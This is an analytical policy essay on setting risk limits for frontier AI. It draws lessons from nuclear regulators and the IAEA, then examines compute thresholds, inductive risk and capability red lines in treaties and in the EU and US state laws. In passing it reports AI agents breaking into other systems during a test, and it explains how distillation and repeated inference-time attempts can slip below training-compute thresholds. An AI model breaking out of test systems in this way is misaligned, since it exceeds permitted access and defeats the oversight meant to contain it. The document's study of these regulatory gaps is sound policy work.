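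If vagueness were the main problem, the NRC could define the duty more precisely. In 1983 it adopted, for trial use, a value of $1,000 for each person-rem avoided. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or the same total spread over several people. By that measure, shielding that spared 50 workers 0.2 rem each per year for ten years would save 100 person-rem and be worth $100,000. With an updated figure, companies would still have the duty but would know when they had done enough, and Congress could debate the number.

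Elected leaders have therefore taken back only part of the value choice. The president said the NRC was too cautious, but he named no level of risk he would accept instead and did not mention the 0.1 per cent goals in his order. If an accident happened, voters could blame him for demanding speed, and he could reply that the commission had set the limits. A president who wanted to reclaim the choice openly could ask Congress to approve a higher risk or a lower price for avoiding it, and let scientists report their findings about low doses.

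### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could copy the procedure the NRC and HSE used to set their risk figures, including the workshops, the trial period and the published comments, but the figures themselves would be much harder to copy.

Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of components, with a margin for what they may have missed, but the commissioners decided in 1990 that the results were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. An AI regulator has far less evidence on which to base an estimate, and would find it hard to justify granting or refusing a licence because an estimate fell just on one side of a limit.

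HSE noted in 1992 that nobody could test a computer program on every possible combination of inputs. It rejected any claim that a reactor safety program would fail less often than about 1 time in 10,000 when needed, and it insisted on a simpler backup system that did not depend on the software. A reactor rarely needs its emergency shutdown, but a chatbot with the same failure rate that answered a billion requests a day would fail 100,000 times a day. An AI regulator could still apply the idea of a simple backup by requiring safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves, such as strict limits on which computers it can reach.

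Reactor experts also agree on roughly how an accident unfolds, from the loss of cooling to the damaged core, the failed containment and the dose that people receive. They disagree about the probabilities and the effect of low doses, but agreeing on the sequence lets them set a separate target for each step. There is no agreed sequence for AI disasters. A frontier model might help a terrorist, break into other systems during a test as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or cause harm in a way nobody has thought of, and a barrier against one of these may do nothing to prevent the others.

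The NRC's goals don't cover deliberate misuse. The commissioners left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the 1983 version because they saw no basis for measuring those risks, and said only that everything necessary would be done to keep them very low. Misuse is one of the main dangers that an AI red line on biological weapons is supposed to prevent. A regulator that followed the NRC's example would have to leave misuse out of its risk calculation and rely on judgement instead, which makes political authorization more important.

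Most people at risk from a reactor live near it, so officials can invite them to an inquiry, plan their evacuation and measure their risk separately. An AI model might put anyone in the world at risk, so the same limit on each person's risk could allow far more deaths. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and each has a 5 in 10 million chance of being killed by it each year, the plant kills one of them every 2,000 years on average. The same risk for 8 billion people would mean an average of 4,000 deaths a year. That average could also reflect a small chance of a single disaster that killed millions.

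Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) saw that limiting individual risk was not enough for large accidents. In 1988 it suggested a separate limit for a whole programme of reactors, under which one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable. By 1992 it found such a limit difficult or impossible to set from current estimates, because nobody knew what future reactors would be like. It preferred a limit for each plant. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty with models that nobody has built yet.

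HSE also had to leave several French reactors out of its calculations. An accident at one of them could in principle reach southern Britain, and HSE treated this as an existing risk that the country accepted. British voters had no say in how cautious the French regulator should be. Most countries are in the same position with frontier AI, because foreign companies train the models and foreign regulators, if any, decide whether the models are safe enough.

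## The IAEA secretariat and technical limits in international agreements

Countries that face danger from a technology developed abroad can try to agree common rules by treaty, and several proposals for frontier AI take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), for example, proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safeguards and monitor countries' compliance with them. States founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors have much less power than a national nuclear regulator, since they cannot close a plant or fine its owner.

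### Who inspects, who judges and who acts

The IAEA's checks on whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use are called safeguards. The secretariat, headed by a director general, carries them out and reports the results. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

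The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides by majority vote whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. It reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the action.

If inspectors find that a country's plutonium accounts do not balance, they can say how much is missing and whether the official explanation fits their measurements. Governments then decide whether this amounts to non-compliance and how to respond.

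This arrangement largely meets the objection that experts must be accountable to elected leaders, because the experts cannot punish anyone. But their reports can lead to sanctions or even war, and voters can influence the staff only through their own government, which has at most one seat on the Board.

### The significant quantity

The "significant quantity" is the number that matters most in the inspectors' daily work. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines it as roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors plan their work at a plant so they can conclude that nobody has diverted this much. If the significant quantity were smaller, they would have to measure more precisely and visit some sites more often.

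The standard safeguards agreement requires timely detection of "significant quantities" but gives no figures. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of experts submitted figures in 1977. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) traces those figures to a 1967 United Nations document.

Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted the IAEA to cut the quantities about eightfold. They argued that the relevant knowledge had spread since the 1960s, so the IAEA should assume that any country might have it. They also pointed out that a government could take a little material from each of several plants, so the limit for one plant should be well below what a single weapon requires.

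They use an imaginary fuel plant to illustrate what is at stake. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in its machinery, and the operators can measure this only to within 10 per cent. The uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year, so it takes about five years to approach 8 kg and cause the IAEA serious concern. If the limit were 1 kg, the IAEA would have to ask for a shutdown and a full clean-out within the first year.

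The IAEA hardly disputed the physics. In a 1994 Wall Street Journal article that Cochran and Paine reprint, its spokesman, David Kyd, said the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." He thought a lower threshold could easily double the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year. The head of the safeguards department wrote to the two critics that repeated reviews of the technical factors and the cost of inspections had not found enough reason for a change.

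An extra $68 million would have cost the 121 member states an average of little more than half a million dollars each, so the inspection budget can hardly be the whole explanation. Companies that handled plutonium would also have had to pay. An executive at one of them said that refitting every plant to measure smaller amounts would "drive the economics haywire", and suspected that the critics really wanted to shut the industry down.

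There are better arguments for the old values. The letter explained that inspectors always have some chance of noticing a smaller diversion, so a government that takes 7 kg could still be caught. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could build a weapon with less material and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". But safeguards are mainly a check on governments, which have far more expertise than terrorists.

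American regulators applied their strictest security rules to any site with at least 2 kg of plutonium, a quarter of the IAEA's figure. The comparison is not exact, since guarding 2 kg is easier than measuring a whole plant's contents that precisely. Still, the difference suggests that governments choose different numbers for different purposes, depending on how burdensome each one is for them.

States may reasonably decide that tighter accounting is not worth the money. But the IAEA defines the significant quantity only by the material needed for a bomb, so a voter who reads the definition would not guess that the figure also depends partly on cost. The IAEA could have published the experts' best estimate next to the larger quantity that states were willing to pay to detect, and governments would then have had to defend the difference.

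### Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025

Before the invasion of Iraq, the secretariat contradicted the United States, the most powerful country on the Board. The United States and Britain said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They cited Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which the US said were for enriching uranium, and reports that it had sought uranium from Niger.

On 7 March 2003 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his staff had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He said the tubes were probably for rockets and the documents about Niger were not authentic. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began less than two weeks after the report. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group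 concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

The inspectors had correctly reported a finding that their largest funder, the United States, did not want. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei but gave up because it lacked support on the Board. He was independent partly because no single government could dismiss him or block his reappointment. His independence did not stop the Iraq war, because the secretariat has no say in what governments do with its findings.

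The Iranian case is harder to judge. In November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive report on Iran's nuclear activities. The secretariat delivered it on 31 May 2025 and concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also wrote that it had no credible indications of a similar programme under way.

On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day. A few days later the director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

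Iran called the report political and said it relied on forged documents from Israel. Outsiders cannot fully check this because much of the evidence is confidential. Grossi's later statement counts somewhat against the accusation, since it was inconvenient for the governments that had attacked Iran or supported the attack. But the United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted both the request for the report and the resolution that followed it. Governments can influence fact-finding without changing the findings, by choosing which questions the staff must answer and by when.

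States had kept the significant quantity unchanged partly to save money on inspections, but it also affected how dangerous Iran appeared. By May 2025 Iran had about 409 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which contained up to 245 kg of uranium-235. That is nearly ten significant quantities, so press reports said Iran had enough material for nine or ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further. With Cochran and Paine's proposed value of 3 kg, the same stockpile would have counted as about eighty significant quantities.

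After the war, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left the country. A national regulator can usually get a court order to enter a plant, but in practice the IAEA's staff need the government's consent, and a government that dislikes their findings can withdraw it.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

Inspectors also need to know where to look. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq, and many people thought the agency had failed, according to an IAEA-published extract from David Fischer's history. The agency's safeguards had concentrated on material that governments declared. They also occupied many inspectors in countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, whether or not those countries were under suspicion.

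The secretariat gradually adopted what it calls the state-level concept. Staff use everything they know about a country to work out how it could obtain material for a weapon, then concentrate on the most important steps. Two countries with identical reactors may therefore receive different numbers of inspections.

From 2012 Russia led objections to this approach, and several developing countries shared them. They feared that staff would treat countries unequally, rely on intelligence from rival governments and expand inspections without the Board's approval. The secretariat replied that it was not claiming any new legal powers and would use only objective factors, such as a country's nuclear facilities and the agency's experience there. In 2014 the Board took note of a fuller explanation but did not formally approve it.

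The objection has some force even if the staff are impartial. The IAEA's glossary says that this analysis does not judge a country's intentions, but staff must still set targets, such as the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity. If they set that target at 50 per cent, they accept an even chance of missing such a diversion. The inspection plan for each country is also an internal document.

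Equal treatment would be worse if it meant spending most of the budget where the danger is smallest. As a sensible compromise, the Board could approve the targets and the permitted factors, and staff could apply them without consulting governments about each country. Governments would then be accountable for how much risk they accept, but could not exempt an ally from an inspection.

### Who could change the limit in an AI treaty

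*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements. Four would prohibit training above a compute limit, which is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in one proposal, 10<sup>25</sup> in another and 10<sup>27</sup> in the other two. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, whereas the argument over plutonium was about a factor of eight.

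Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities, because they fear such AI would cause human extinction. They concede that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and call their numbers guesses. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

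A low limit also requires closer inspection. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At that rate, 1,600 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in a week but would need about 19 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can mostly detect data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, while much smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. This explains why Scher and colleagues want every cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. As with plutonium, the limit chosen depends partly on how much inspection governments will accept.

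The draft treaty creates a technical body led by a director-general and places it under an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China.

| Power | IAEA | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting | Secretariat | Technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| Finding a violation | Board of Governors, by majority | Executive Council, presumably by consensus |
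| Changing the technical limit | Member states, on expert advice | Director-general for 30 days, then the Executive Council |
| Responding to a violation | Security Council | Executive Council can call for sanctions, and any party may act to stop dangerous AI development |

If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can change the limit on training compute immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either Council member can veto it. The technical body proposes less urgent changes, which either member can also veto. Other countries can only recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore.

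The emergency power resembles the Treasury's 28-day power over the Bank of England, except that here the expert overrules the politicians. Like emergency orders from ministers, it would be safer to use for tightening an AI limit than for loosening one, but the draft does not clearly forbid loosening. The draft also does not say whether the director-general may reissue a vetoed order.

The veto lets a government that wants more powerful AI loosen the limit in practice by blocking every reduction. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but they also report that better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that pace, a developer could do with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after six years what now takes more than 700 times as much, so an unchanged limit would allow increasingly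 capable AI. The draft tries to slow these improvements by banning some AI research, but the ban is probably harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

The director-general would also be less secure than ElBaradei was. Both members would have to agree on the appointment, so either could refuse a second term to a director-general whose findings it disliked. Dismissal mid-term would presumably also require both to agree, which is better protection.

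For citizens of other democracies, the chain of accountability would be very long. German voters, for example, would live under a limit that only the American and Chinese governments could change, and China's government is not elected. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve any German training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a licensing power that the IAEA's inspectors do not have.

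The German Constitutional Court accepted the European Union's chain of accountability in 1993 partly because member states could leave. Under this draft, a country may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. If other countries then have credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence, they may take military action against it. Scher and colleagues make the terms this severe because one country outside the treaty could endanger everyone. But such terms would make continued membership weak evidence that a country's citizens still agreed.

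### Which powers to delegate

The IAEA's record supports delegating fact-finding. Powerful governments rejected its staff's conclusion about Iraq, which turned out to be right. Governments that distrust one another need a body whose chip counts and data centre inspections they can all use. One success doesn't prove that the staff will always be independent, but the alternative is for each government to rely on its own intelligence services, which did worse in 2003.

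The same record offers little support for letting a secretariat set limits. Experts recommended the significant quantity, but member states decided whether to keep it, as the agency's spokesman said. An AI secretariat that could choose a limit between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have a power that the IAEA's staff never had, even over a much narrower range.

Supporters of delegation could reply by citing the significant quantity as a warning. States have kept the same values for decades although the agency admitted they were too high, and an AI limit could become useless much sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes the 10<sup>25</sup> limit, calls for an expert panel to revise it regularly and for regulators to be able to change it quickly.

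They also suggest that the panel could lower the limit when a new model performs as well as an older one on a broad set of tests but needed less computing. If governments started at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the computing needed fell threefold a year, the limit after two years would be 10<sup>25</sup>/9, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Governments would have decided how capable a model may be, and the experts would only measure how much computing is needed to reach that capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must still choose the tests and a safety margin, and governments should approve both.

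Under the formula, the lower limit could also take effect automatically unless the member states voted against it within, say, 60 days, so that a government could no longer loosen the rules by blocking a decision. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a precedent for giving more countries a say. Its parties can tighten the agreed limits on chemicals by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the result binds all of them.

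The United States and China might refuse to join an AI treaty on those terms. If they insisted on a veto, the secretariat should at least publish its own estimate of the right limit each year, and any government that blocked that limit should have to explain why in public.

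## Value choices in compute thresholds

Compute limits in AI treaties are still proposals, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have already enacted compute thresholds. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the states' is 10<sup>26</sup>. These laws mostly require developers of models above the threshold to assess the risks and disclose information about them, and none bans a model for exceeding it. An engineer can calculate whether a model exceeds a threshold, but where to set the threshold depends on which mistakes a society would rather make.

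### Why lawmakers count computing

Developers need to know whether a law on dangerous models will cover their model, preferably before they build it. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but developers know roughly how much computing a large training run will use because they have to arrange the chips in advance. That total is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do, since more computing has tended to produce more capable models.

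Compute is also harder to hide than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that large training runs need physical sites and a lot of power, and that governments can restrict access to the best chips. Even so, regulators mostly rely on developers to report how much compute they use, as Ansari finds the EU, the United States and Britain have all done.

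California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives a good idea of what lawmakers want from a threshold. It orders the state's technology department to review the definition of a frontier model every year and lists five things to consider, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out. They are:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- comments from companies, academics and others;
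- whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether outsiders can verify the result.

The department must also keep the definition in line with the science. But the five factors don't include how well the compute threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

### Why computing is a poor measure of danger

Better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, while Scher and colleagues put the improvement at about threefold a year. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would need only 10<sup>25</sup> in about four and a half years at the slower rate, or in about two years at the faster one.

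Distillation has a similar effect. A developer collects a large model's answers to a huge number of questions and trains a small model to imitate them. The small model can pick up many of the large one's abilities with much less computing. California's definition includes the computing a developer uses to modify an existing model, but it does not clearly include the computing somebody else used to train the large model.

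Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computing after training, while the model works on a task. Suppose a model finds a way into a protected computer system in only 5 per cent of attempts, but can tell when an attempt has worked. If it tries 60 times, it has about a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.95). The computing used for those attempts does not count towards the training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model does enough work at the time of use, which would put the model well below every threshold now in law.

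A threshold can therefore cover models that are far from the frontier and miss smaller ones with worrying abilities, a problem the Carnegie Endowment (2025) raises in discussing state AI bills. Ansari still considers thresholds useful as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, takes a similar view. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises policymakers to be ready to replace the measure itself as well as the number.

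### Two kinds of mistake

Even perfect information about every model would not tell a legislature which threshold to choose. The following numbers are invented.

| | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Higher threshold | 10 | 3 | 7 |

With the lower threshold, the state regulates 30 more models and catches one more dangerous one. If *H* is the harm that catching this model prevents, and *C* is the cost of regulating one model, the lower threshold is better only if

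*H > 30 × C*.

Two engineers could read the data correctly and still recommend different thresholds. One might recommend the higher threshold because nearly a third of the models it covers are dangerous, compared with a tenth for the lower one. The other might recommend the lower threshold because it misses fewer dangerous models. Better tests and surveys would improve the counts in the table, but they could not show how many developers a society should burden to avoid one disaster.

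The dispute over a federal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP follows the same pattern. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for federal safety legislation by pointing to biological attacks and the loss of human control. David Sacks points to the costs for small developers. Amodei is mostly talking about *H* and Sacks about *C*, so they could agree on every count of models and still want different laws.

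### The argument from inductive risk

Testers have to judge from incomplete evidence which models are dangerous, though the example assumes that somebody knows. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists can make such judgements without relying on values. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence "inductive risk".

Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so a scientist who accepts the claim has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement. For example, people want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles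 has no defects.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists do not need to accept or reject anything, because they can report how probable a claim is and let others act on it. He pointed out that people use the same finding for different purposes. Scientists who test a batch of polio vaccine cannot say how much certainty is enough, because that depends on whether a doctor will give the vaccine to children or a vet will give it to animals.

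Suppose the fourth dangerous model in the table is a borderline case. If the testers call it dangerous, the lower threshold catches one more dangerous model than the higher one does. If they call it harmless, both thresholds catch three, and the lower one has no advantage. Jeffrey would tell the testers to report a probability instead of choosing either label. If they reported a 60 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, legislators could ask whether 0.6 × *H* is greater than 30 × *C*.

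Rudner had anticipated this argument. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 60 per cent has accepted the claim that the probability is 60 per cent, and must again decide whether the evidence for that claim is good enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that being fairly confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence.

Heather Douglas's version of the argument, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is harder to rebut because she looks at how scientists produce the evidence. In one of her cases, research on the toxic chemical dioxin, different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver over the years and counted different numbers of tumours. They had to classify even the unclear slides. Counting those as cancer made regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while counting them as healthy made regulators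 more likely to allow a harmful one.

AI testers make similar choices, such as when to stop looking for a better way to prompt the model. The testers who reported 60 per cent might have reported 80 per cent if they had searched for another month.

Douglas is right that such choices come before any probability, but Jeffrey's advice is still useful. Testers can publish the 60 per cent figure with the choices behind it, and say how much different choices would change it. Legislators can then see whether the difference affects their decision.

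But Jeffrey's defence does not cover a body that sets the threshold itself, because his scientist stays neutral by leaving the decision to someone else. A regulator that picks 10<sup>25</sup> over 10<sup>26</sup> is making the decision, so its choice involves values even if Jeffrey is right about science.

### Reports and bans

The right threshold also depends on what happens to a model that crosses it. In the invented example, suppose the fourth dangerous model would do $5 billion in harm. Requiring a safety report costs $1 million per model and prevents a tenth of the harm. A ban prevents all of it, but society loses $1 billion in benefits for each model banned.

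| Duty | Harm prevented by catching one more dangerous model | Cost of covering 30 more models | Better threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report | $0.5 billion | $0.03 billion | Lower |
| Ban | $5 billion | $30 billion | Higher |

The better threshold differs between the two rows, even though the models and the harm are the same in both. A legislature therefore cannot sensibly ask experts for the right number until it has decided what the number will trigger. It should also be wary of later attaching a ban to a number chosen for a reporting duty.

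SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million in response to the bill's opponents.

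Illinois kept California's threshold but added duties. It was the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also forbids the largest developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. A company can lift this prohibition by filing and paying, so it burdens developers far less than the bans on large training runs in some draft treaties.

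A reporting duty also provides evidence for later decisions, which Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe as a central aim of SB 53. This is a reason to set a reporting threshold fairly low. Developers do not have to report on models below the threshold, so if it is too high, legislators may never find out what it misses.

### Who pays and who is spared

Complying with a rule costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. A safety programme that costs $5 million a year takes 1 per cent of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, but 10 per cent if it earns $50 million. The choice of threshold can therefore affect which companies survive as well as how safe their models are.

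California deals with this by adding a revenue threshold. A frontier developer has the full set of duties only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer below that threshold has to publish a much simpler report on each model. The bill originally set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it in response to opponents.

The revenue threshold protects smaller firms, but a company's revenue does not show how dangerous its models are. If two companies with revenues of $600 million and $400 million trained equally capable models, only the first would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk. The second might be a start-up that has raised a lot of money from investors but not sold much yet. Legislators may still decide that keeping the market open to newcomers is worth this gap. That is a judgement about competition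 and fairness, and expertise in AI does not qualify anyone to make it for the public.

In October 2026, Sacks wrote that the draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He added that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Adding a revenue threshold like California's would address much of his objection without raising the compute threshold.

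He has a point about "eventually", though. The computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, by Ansari's figures. If a start-up that trains with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today increased its training compute at that pace, it would cross 10<sup>25</sup> in about 20 months.

### A number that ages in two directions

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers train them with more compute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If legislators leave the threshold unchanged, laws meant for a few companies could apply to many.

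Better algorithms also let increasingly capable models fall below the threshold. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2026 can give real help with building a biological weapon. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold each year, another developer could build an equally dangerous model in 2029 with about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold.

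Whether to raise or lower an old threshold therefore depends on its purpose. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time, the threshold should rise. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and review it periodically. If the law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold should fall, as it would under the treaty formula that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

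California chose to keep its definition focused on the most advanced models. SB 53 requires the technology department to recommend updates so that the definition covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The EU's AI Act similarly defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

A reasonable argument for this approach is that the newest abilities are the least understood, while governments and companies have had time to prepare for older ones. But instructions for a biological weapon are just as deadly after a better model comes out. The danger may even grow as training gets cheaper, since more people can then build a model that can provide them. An agency told only to keep the number "up to date" would have to choose between these purposes itself, so the legislature should state which one it wants.

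### Who may change the number

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Parliament or the Council can block such an act, and EU law bars the Commission from using one to change the essential elements of the legislation.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In February 2026, its priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, Bertuzzi reported for the news service MLex in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). He wrote that tens of models would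 probably exceed the threshold in the coming months.

The European Commission's *Article 51* shows the compute threshold still at 10<sup>25</sup> on 27 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since. The Council and the Parliament had amended other parts of the long and contested Act in May, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. Delegation allowed the Commission to change the threshold quickly but set no deadline for doing so.

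An outdated threshold does less damage in the EU than it might elsewhere, because it only creates a presumption. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose the risks the law is meant to address. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

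California considered giving an agency the final decision on which models and developers to cover, but decided against it. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. An early version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns. The technology department can now only recommend changes, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

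Illinois also seeks advice, and its engrossed text requires the state's emergency management agency to report every year from 2029, including any "recommended updates to this Act". Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, explains that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the Act shares the other two laws' scope and definitions and adds an oversight office. A general rulemaking power would not normally let such an office change a definition in the statute, so the legislature would have to vote on a new compute threshold unless the Act clearly provided otherwise.

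A Trump administration executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency, Crowell & Moring reports. The director may well know things about hacking tools that legislators don't. But an intelligence agency rarely explains its reasons in public, so people outside the government would struggle to contest the figure it chose.

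| Who may change the number | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature, on an agency's advice | California's SB 53 | Legislators may ignore the advice |
| An agency, by regulation | California's vetoed SB 1047 | No elected representative has to approve the change |
| The executive, unless legislators object | EU AI Act | The executive may do nothing |
| A single official | US executive order | The reasons may stay secret |

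### A procedure for a number that goes out of date

The EU's design comes closest to what a compute threshold needs, but it should have a deadline. The legislature would first settle the questions that measurement can't answer: whether the law follows the frontier or a fixed level of danger, what duty the threshold triggers, and which companies to spare. It could also set a rough exchange rate between the two kinds of mistake, such as telling the agency to cover up to 30 more models if this is likely to catch one more dangerous one. The estimates would be too uncertain for the agency to apply that rate mechanically, but it would have to explain any threshold that departed far from what the rate implied.

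The agency would then publish a decision and its reasons every year, even if it decided to change nothing. It could move the threshold within a range set by the legislature, perhaps from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and each change would take effect after 60 days unless legislators rejected it. These rules would deal with the Commission's inaction and the risk that a busy legislature ignores good advice.

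The US Congress could not keep a simple veto of this kind, because the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in 1983. Congress could instead guarantee a vote on the agency's proposal within 60 days. That would be slower if the vote failed, but elected representatives would have to take a public position on the threshold.

The agency would not need much insulation from politicians, because they would be less tempted to break a promise about a threshold than one about a red line for finished models. An ordinary department could do the work if it had the staff and published its data. It should also be able to apply the rules to individual models below the threshold, as the Commission can, because no compute threshold will catch a small model that is unusually dangerous.

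These light controls are suitable only for reporting duties. If the agency sets a reporting threshold too low, some companies write unnecessary reports, and the agency can correct the number the following year. If the threshold triggers a ban, setting it too low could keep useful medicines from patients, and setting it too high could permit a model that nobody can recall. The legislature should vote on every change to a threshold that triggers a ban, except that an agency could tighten it temporarily in an emergency.

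## Value choices in capability red lines

A compute threshold covers models that are probably dangerous. A capability red line is meant to cover only those that actually are, so it is more precise but harder to write. Before anyone can apply a ban on models that would "substantially help" an amateur make a biological weapon, someone has to make at least six choices.

| Choice | A lenient answer | A strict answer |
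|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Deaths from weapons | Also manipulation and discrimination |
| How severe? | A pandemic like COVID-19 | An incident that kills 50 people |
| How likely? | More than 1 in 10,000 a year | Any increase at all |
| Compared with what? | Models already on sale | A world without AI |
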